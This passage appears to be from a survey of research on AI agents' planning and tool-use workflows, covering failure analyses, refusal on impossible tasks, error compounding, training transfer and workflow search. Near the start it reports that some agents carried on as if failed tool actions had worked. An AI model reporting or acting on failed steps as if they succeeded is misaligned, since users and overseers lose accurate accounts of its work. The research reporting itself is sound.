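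ThinkingBox, which follows whole runs, found that on average across 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved an agent that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. The share was highest for two of the best models, GPT-6 Astra (97.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (96.4%).

These figures are shares of each model's failures, so they don't mean that the better models recover less often. The last two columns below show them as shares of all attempts, calculated by multiplying each figure by the model's failure rate.

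| Model | Failed attempts | Share of failures with an unrecovered error | Attempts that failed this way | Attempts with a wrong state update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 96.4% | 32.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 89.6% | 31.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 97.0% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.9% | 78.1% | 53.0% | 5.9% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 67.4% | 54.4% | 22.4% |

In a wrong state update, the agent successfully changes a record but leaves it in the wrong state. This happened in more than a fifth of o3-pro's attempts, but in less than 1% of those by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Unrecovered errors also fell, but much more slowly, so they now make up almost all the remaining failures.

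Li, Ko and colleagues gave each failure one label based on visible signs in the record, and they caution that the labels do not fully explain what caused the failures. For example, a lookup may fail because the agent copied the wrong customer number earlier, so the original error was a wrong value.

Agents in *ASIWorld* seemed better at recovering, since most eventually got past explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. Trial and error is riskier in business tasks.

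### Tasks that cannot be done

Sun and colleagues also took 100 solvable tasks and made each one impossible in four ways. They added contradictory constraints, removed necessary information, removed a necessary tool, or made an image inaccessible. The correct response was to refuse, and the table gives the refusal rates.

| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
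|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 61% | 10% | 2% | 44% |

Models noticed contradictions fairly reliably, probably because both conflicting statements were in the text. They were much worse at noticing that something was missing. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the test needs a check for excessive caution. The broken-tool test provides a rough check, and no model refused more than 2% of the time on it.

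Better planners were not consistently better at refusing. GPT-4o wrote far fewer correct plans than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but averaged 53% on these tasks, compared with their 47% and 40% respectively. A model that is good at completing plans may also be good at filling gaps with assumptions, for example by choosing a departure city for the Seoul trip that the employee never mentioned. Asking the employee would be better than guessing or refusing, but this test counts only refusal as correct.

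### Which failures have faded

Errors in individual calls have declined the most. In ToolScan, small models from 2023 to early 2025 often invented function names or wrote unreadable calls, while GPT-4 already made few such errors. By 2025, models in FuncBenchGen rarely called functions that did not exist. Albayaydh and colleagues list single-turn tool choice, short web-browsing tasks and narrowly defined programming tasks among the abilities that have clearly improved.

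Newer models leave fewer gaps when they write whole plans. Sun and colleagues found missing subtasks in 33.5% of GPT-4o's plans and 2.9% of GPT-5's. Format errors have declined in ordinary tool calls but not in every complex format. In OrchestrationBench, for example, GPT-5 produced unusable outputs.

Constraint violations, unrecovered tool errors and unjustified attempts at impossible tasks have proved more persistent. Repetition also persists, at least in open-weight models. Catovic reports similar behaviour from Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found the Qwen model about twice as aggressive as GLM-5.2 in calling tools. To avoid any of these failures, the agent has to notice a problem that no schema or error message identifies, or change course after a warning.

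### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of success. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the whole task fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls it a useful null model but not a confirmed law.

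Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing with Insights* that capable agents often repair early mistakes, so many errors are not fatal. Suppose the agent in the example makes a mistake in 5% of steps but repairs half of those mistakes in time. Only 2.5% of steps then contain a fatal error, and the chance of success rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs four-fifths of its mistakes, the chance is 82%.

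Errors are not independent either, because some tasks are harder for an agent than others. If nine tasks in ten have a 99% success rate per step and the tenth has 59%, the average is still 95%. But the agent completes about 74% of 20-step tasks, because most of the errors occur in tasks that it would fail anyway.

ThinkingBox shows this clustering across repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5%, yet it solved nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. If every task were equally hard, it would have done so for only about 0.03% of them (0.665²⁰).

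Errors can also lead to more errors within a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that this happens in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. The estimates come from reading runs by hand, and it is often debatable which steps were wrong. Later errors matter because an agent can sometimes recover from the first one, and they make recovery harder.

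Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, attributed 63% of failed steps in three business workflows to an earlier failure. They counted a failed step as inherited whenever a step it depended on had also failed, so the figure may include some coincidences. In 30 failed runs, they also replaced the original faulty output with a correct one, and the later steps improved in 26. This is stronger evidence that the errors spread, though the agents used older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

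In very long runs, an agent can either succeed or fail completely. *The Horizon Gap* cites Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misunderstood the situation and fell into a loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. An average error rate per step would describe such a system poorly, because it would match neither the good runs nor the bad ones.

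### Do agents mainly lack knowledge of their environment?

Qiao and colleagues examined the GPT-4 workflows with graph scores below 0.5 and concluded that most of the errors probably came from a lack of knowledge about the environment. They count a poor understanding of how actions depend on each other as missing knowledge, a definition so broad that it could cover almost any planning error. The narrower claim that agents mainly lack facts is easier to test. If it is true, giving agents those facts should prevent most of their failures.

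*Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the claim. ComfyUI is a program for creating and editing images, in which users connect modules into a graph. Its many modules interact in ways that experts learn largely by experience. The researchers collected 912 workflows made by users and set 30 aside for testing. They extracted the structure of each remaining workflow, the strategy behind it and a likely user request. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to turn a request into a strategy and the strategy into a workflow outline. GPT-5 helped complete and revise the result.

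The system solved 61.1% of the test tasks, while ComfyAgent, an earlier system running on GPT-5, solved 29.4%. These percentages are averages over three groups of tasks, and the group scores correspond to 18 solved tasks for the system and 9 for ComfyAgent. People ran the workflows and judged the images, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

GPT-5 solved no tasks when it had only the request, and 25.6% when it could retrieve relevant examples. The examples supplied something it lacked, though part of that may have been ComfyUI's file format. The trained system also tended to replace rare modules with common ones, as one would expect if its knowledge came from the training examples.

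Other results weaken the case. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, ComfyBench, the trained system solved 25%, the same as GPT-5 with retrieved examples. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained to go directly from requests to workflow outlines, solved only 33.3% of the original test tasks. If it learned from the same workflows, most of the improvement came from breaking the design process into stages, not from the examples alone.

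Qiao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the benefit of supplying a workflow depends on the task. It raised Qwen-2-72B's success rate in unfamiliar ALFWorld scenes from 56.7% to 62.3%, but the model's WebShop score only from 59.0 to 60.6. A large gain for GPT-4 in ALFWorld therefore doesn't show that missing knowledge is the main problem everywhere.

In ThinkingBox, a more ambiguous case, the 14 models averaged 58.8% on retail tasks and 33.2% on car insurance tasks, even though both need between four and five actions on average. Li, Ko and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with retail. But the insurance policy is also longer (2,471 words compared with 945), so the agents have more rules to follow. They receive these rules in advance, so the difference is at least partly a problem of using information they already have.

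The strongest evidence against the claim comes from failures in which the agent already had the facts. The most common error in GPT-5's complete plans is violating a constraint given in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 16% of those tasks, even though it could see the whole list of remaining tools. In FuncBenchGen, GPT-5 improved substantially when each function repeated values that the model had already received.

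Wang and colleagues looked for such cases directly. In 42% of the failed runs, the original error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in another 11% the agent misread or dropped something it had observed. In 72% of runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. Someone or something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully corrected it.

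These percentages are uncertain because Claude classified the runs and no human checked its categories. Bi and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, working without their diagnostic system, attributed only 18.15% of failures correctly on their data. Wang and colleagues found, however, that Claude placed the original error within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one. The runs also come from older multi-agent systems, so the proportions may differ for current agents.

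Both explanations still apply to recent models. In RoboQuest, failures often began with facts the agents never uncovered and, somewhat less often, with visible facts they ignored. A list of where everything is would help with the undiscovered facts, but an agent that ignores what its camera shows could ignore the list too.

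## Whether workflow generation is a single ability

Qiao and colleagues average a model's scores on function calling, problem solving, embodied tasks and everyday procedures. The average is a good summary if all four depend on the same ability. If they depend on separate skills, a model could be excellent at one and poor at another, and its average would not accurately describe its performance on either.

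If workflow generation is a single ability, training a model to write workflows in one setting should improve its workflows in the others, and models should rank in much the same order in every setting. Both results could also have other causes. Training may teach an output format that all the tests share, and newer or larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Finding these results would therefore be weaker evidence for a single ability than not finding them would be against it.

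### Does training carry over?

After training on WorFBench, Qwen-2-7B beat GPT-4 on one unfamiliar dataset, Seal-Tools (function calls), but not on the other, InterCodeSQL (database tasks). These results depend partly on how good GPT-4 was at each dataset, so comparing each trained model with itself before training is more informative. The table gives graph scores for the two models that Qiao and colleagues trained.

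| Tasks | Qwen-2-7B, before | After | InternLM-2.5-7B, before | After | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar datasets | 43.69 | 70.38 | 45.03 | 69.33 | 52.47 |
| Seal-Tools | 74.75 | 82.82 | 74.43 | 83.72 | 80.25 |
| InterCodeSQL | 39.72 | 48.72 | 42.20 | 50.97 | 54.36 |

Both models gained 8 to 9 points on each unfamiliar dataset, about a third of their gain on familiar ones. Training therefore carried over to the database tasks, though neither model caught up with GPT-4. However, the models had much less room to improve on Seal-Tools, where they gained about a third of the points they had been missing. On InterCodeSQL, they gained only 15% of the missing points.

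Qiao and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to plan structured workflows just by fitting a large amount of data. The gains on unfamiliar datasets make that conclusion look too strong, but they are weak evidence for a single ability because the training data covered all four classes of task. For example, InterCodeSQL was new to the models, but they had trained on operating-system commands, which belong to the same class. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the answer format.

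A stricter test would be to train one copy of a model only on function calls and another only on household tasks, then test both on every type of task. A third copy, trained on unrelated text in the same format, would show how much of any gain came from the format alone.

### Firefly: training on tasks written backwards

The WorFBench models date from 2024 and learned by imitating reference workflows. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, by letting it practise on tool-calling tasks. They needed thousands of tasks with known answers. If a language model invents a request first, the available tools may be unable to fulfil it, and nobody knows the right answer. Lu and colleagues therefore made the tool calls first and wrote the requests afterwards:

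1. They collected 993 tools from 240 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models.
2. A language model judged which tools could use another tool's output. This produced a graph with about 83,000 arrows.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the arrows and made real calls, in sequence or in parallel. The result was 9,749 small graphs of completed calls.
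4. The model picked some of the calls in a graph and wrote a request that their results would answer.
5. A judge model removed requests that were vague, unrealistic or impossible to check, which left 5,144 of 9,275.

One request is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. This takes two independent lookups and a comparison, and the recorded results show that amazon.com was registered three years earlier. The tool graph was essential because, in an early trial without it, the exploring model chose unrelated tools, so almost every task was a single lookup.

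TaskBench also started from a tool graph and wrote the requests afterwards, but in Firefly the real services had already returned the answers.

Live services return changing results and limit repeated calls, so Qwen3-4B was trained in a simulator that replays recorded results. When a call is close to a recorded one, a language model may adapt the recorded result. When a call is too different from the recorded ones, the simulator returns an error, which happened for 34.7% of calls during testing. An agent can therefore fail because it chose a valid sequence of calls that nobody had recorded.

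The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Qwen3-4B attempted each task eight times and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same task. In its standard form, it calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

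If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has −0.58, so training strengthens the choices made in the two successful attempts and weakens those made in the six failed ones. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, training has nothing to compare. Lu and colleagues permanently removed tasks that the model solved all eight times, but kept those it always failed, in case it learned to solve them later.

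| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly's own test tasks | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 49.1% | 62.7% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 36.5% | 52.5% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| MCP-Atlas | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| MCPMark, files | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| MCPMark, databases (easy) | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| MCPMark, databases (standard) | 9.5% | 13.3% |

The improvement on τ²-bench is the most interesting because the model must have learned more than Firefly's format to achieve it. Each Firefly task has a single message from the user, whereas τ²-bench simulates whole conversations with customers. The gain in telecom was small, perhaps because customers there also have to carry out steps on their own phones. MCPMark has only 127 tasks, so the gains on it may amount to a few tasks each.

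On Firefly's own tasks, the trained model nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 42.2%. But unlike Claude, it had been trained on similar tasks in the same simulator.

Imitation achieved most of the improvement that practice did. When Lu and colleagues instead trained the same model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful runs, it reached 38.5%. Much of what the model learned through practice was consistency. Before practice, it solved 43.0% of the test tasks at least once in 16 attempts, and afterward it solved nearly that share on an average single attempt. It also solved some tasks for the first time, since the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose to 57.0%.

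Firefly provides good evidence that calling tools is a general skill that carries over to new tools and to conversations. But every test involved tool calls, so the results don't show whether the same training would help a model plan a recipe or direct a robot.

### Do models rank alike?

In WorFBench, a different model had the highest graph score in each class of task: GPT-4 in function calling, o1-preview in problem solving, Qwen-2-72B in embodied tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in everyday procedures. Out of 19 models, o1-preview came third in function calling and sixth in embodied tasks. Qwen-2-7B, before its extra training, came fourth in function calling and last in everyday procedures.

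A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlations calculated from the published graph scores are 0.71 between function calling and problem solving, 0.79 between function calling and embodied tasks, and 0.82 between problem solving and embodied tasks. Everyday procedures correlate less strongly with the other three, from 0.41 to 0.59.

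These correlations are fairly high, but the models range from Llama-2-13B to GPT-4, and GPT-4 would beat Llama-2-13B on almost any test. Among the six models with the highest averages, the rank correlation between function calling and problem solving is −0.60. That figure is unreliable, because six models is a small sample and selecting them by their average pushes the correlation down. But it suggests that the agreement in the full list comes mainly from the gap between strong and weak models.

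OrchestrationBench compares two skills, planning and function calling, instead of two settings. Across 18 models, Ahn and colleagues report a correlation between the two scores of 0.92 in English and 0.78 in Korean. One model, EXAONE-4.0-32B, strongly affects these figures. Its English planning score was close to zero and its function-calling score was the lowest, and a single point so far from the others can create a high correlation by itself.

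| Models included | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Without EXAONE-4.0-32B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Without EXAONE-4.0-32B and GPT-4.1-nano | 0.40 | 0.37 |

EXAONE's English result mainly reflects formatting, which is a good reason to leave it out. That doesn't apply to GPT-4.1-nano, which is a weak model, so the last row only shows how much the correlation depends on one more point. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.75. Leaving out weak models also tends to lower a correlation by narrowing the range of scores.

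Planning and function calling therefore seem to be related, but much less closely than the 0.92 correlation suggests. In English, Qwen3-32B came third in planning and fourteenth in function calling. Ahn and colleagues emphasise the differences, noting that models varied much more in planning than in function calling. The ability to recognise when not to make a call was even more weakly correlated with planning, at 0.58 in English and 0.45 in Korean across all 18 models.

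Writing a workflow can also be separated from carrying it out. In ALFWorld, workflows from the trained Qwen-2-7B helped GPT-4 and Qwen-2-72B, which are far larger models. The small model had learned how household tasks usually go, and the larger ones were better at acting on that knowledge. Being good at separate actions isn't enough either. In RoboQuest, agents that performed most isolated skills reliably still failed most full tasks.

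These results are consistent with models having a general ability that applies across settings, along with skills and knowledge specific to each one. A model's overall strength roughly predicts how well it will do in a new setting, but not which of two strong models will do better.

### Searching for a workflow

A system can also find a good workflow by searching through many candidates instead of relying on a model to write one correctly. AFlow did this in 2024 for workflows made of model calls, and *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to workflows that call real tools. FLOWSCOUT requires records of past requests, each with a good answer and a verified list of tool calls. For travel, it had 101 tools and used 217 past requests for the search and 87 more to choose the best candidate.

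Each candidate receives a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = ½ × (tool score + answer score)

The tool score is the number of calls that match the record in the right order, with the same arguments, divided by the number of calls in the longer of the two lists. If the record has two calls and the workflow makes both plus an unnecessary third, the tool score is 2/3. A judge model provides the answer score by rating correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. The search then works as follows:

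1. **Start.** A program finds the most common pattern of tool calls in the records and replaces each tool with an open slot. The system adds a model call at the beginning to plan and another at the end to write the answer.
2. **Select.** The system chooses an existing workflow to improve.
3. **Expand.** GPT-4o reads what went wrong when that workflow ran and proposes changes, such as a new node, a conditional branch or a better prompt.
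4. **Run.** The system runs the changed workflow on the past requests and calculates its reward.
5. **Update.** The system adds the reward to the averages of the new workflow and all the workflows it came from, then returns to step 2.

The search lasts at most 30 rounds and stops early if five rounds in a row bring no improvement on the requests reserved for choosing the winner.

This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search, because the workflows form a tree in which each one branches off from the workflow it modifies. A workflow can have up to three direct descendants. Once it has all three, the system moves on to the one with the highest value of

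*Q* + λ √( ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1) )

*Q* is the descendant's average reward, *n* is how often the search has visited it, and *N* is how often the search has visited its parent. The second term favours workflows the search has rarely tried. The weight λ shrinks over time, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has worked. The table shows this with illustrative numbers for a parent visited eight times.

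| Workflow | Average reward | Visits | Value early on, λ = 0.5 | Value later, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 4 | 0.93 | **0.67** |
| Y | 0.45 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Z | 0.50 | 1 | **1.02** | 0.60 |

Early on, the system chooses Z because it has tried it only once. Later, it chooses X, which has the best average.

In the travel domain, the starting workflow scored 0.3420 on the 87 reserved requests. The best one, found in round 14, scored 0.7164. One test request asked for the distance from Birmingham to Sacramento and for hotels in Sacramento. The workflow called two distance tools, one for kilometres and one for miles. A model call then detected that the hotels were missing, and a conditional branch started a hotel search before the final step wrote the answer.

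The next table gives average results on new requests in finance, sports, travel and weather. GPT-4o-mini carried out the steps for all three systems.

| System | Tool score | Answer score | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.390 | 0.627 | 11.4 s |
| AFlow | – | 0.617 | 18.4 s |
| FlowScout | 0.752 | 0.738 | 22.8 s |

FlowScout has a large advantage in tool calls, though the score penalises valid calls that differ from the recorded ones. The answer scores are harder to trust because the judge apparently gave considerable credit for plausible text. AFlow's workflows made no real tool calls and had the model simulate the results, yet scored almost as high as ReAct, which used real tools.

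### Does the ability belong to the model or to the search?

In FlowScout, one model proposes changes, another carries out the steps, and a program decides which candidates to keep. Changing only the program had a large effect on the answer score. In the finance domain, Hao and colleagues replaced the tree search with beam search, which keeps only the three best candidates at each step. With the same number of candidates, the answer score fell from 0.735 to 0.533, while the tool score rose slightly from 0.658 to 0.677. The starting workflow, with no search, had an answer score of 0.212.

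Once the search had found a workflow, changing the model that carried it out had little effect on the answer score. With DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-4o-mini, that score stayed above 98% of its original value, though the tool score fell by 11% to 16%. GPT-4o proposed the changes to the workflow in every experiment, so the results don't show how much the search depends on that model's suggestions. Running the same search with a weaker model, or with random changes, would help show this.

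Replacing the tools had a larger effect. When Hao and colleagues swapped the finance tools for similar ones that the search had never used, FlowScout's answer score fell from 0.735 to 0.675, while ReAct's barely changed. FlowScout still scored higher, but its lead shrank by over 40%. Part of what the search had found was therefore specific to the original tools.

In other systems, a small trained network designs the workflow and the language model only carries out the steps. *GraphFlow* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that reads the request and picks operations from a shared graph, and reports an average improvement of about 5 percentage points over earlier methods on five benchmarks. *FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to build a workflow one operation at a time, so that it produces high-scoring workflows more often.

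The FlowMAS experiments help separate the workflow's contribution from the model's. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reading.

| Language model | Model alone | With AFlow | With FlowMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 79.1 | 84.5 | 86.9 |

Every model scored higher with a better workflow, but switching to a better model raised scores more. Gemma on its own scored higher than Llama with the best workflow. FlowMAS added fewer points to the stronger models, though it closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score for each of them.

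A search can also miss good workflows that are available to it. Wang and colleagues gave AFlow extra operations of little use for programming, including one that writes fictional stories about the problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, AFlow's score on a set of programming tasks fell from 65.1% with 10 available operations to 58.8% with 20. Every workflow possible with 10 operations was still possible with 20, but AFlow didn't find one as good, even though it used more than twice as many tokens. FlowMAS's score fell less, from 69.6% to 65.6%.

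A high score for a searched workflow therefore reflects the whole system, including the past requests and answers that guide the search. In Yue and colleagues' terms, FlowScout produces a reusable template before deployment, whereas a model in WorFBench writes a new graph for each request. A company with hundreds of recorded trips could search for a reliable travel workflow and use it for the next trip to Seoul. If an employee asks for something the company has never handled before, it has no records for scoring candidate workflows. The result depends on how well the model can plan the task without them, which the searched workflow's score does not measure.
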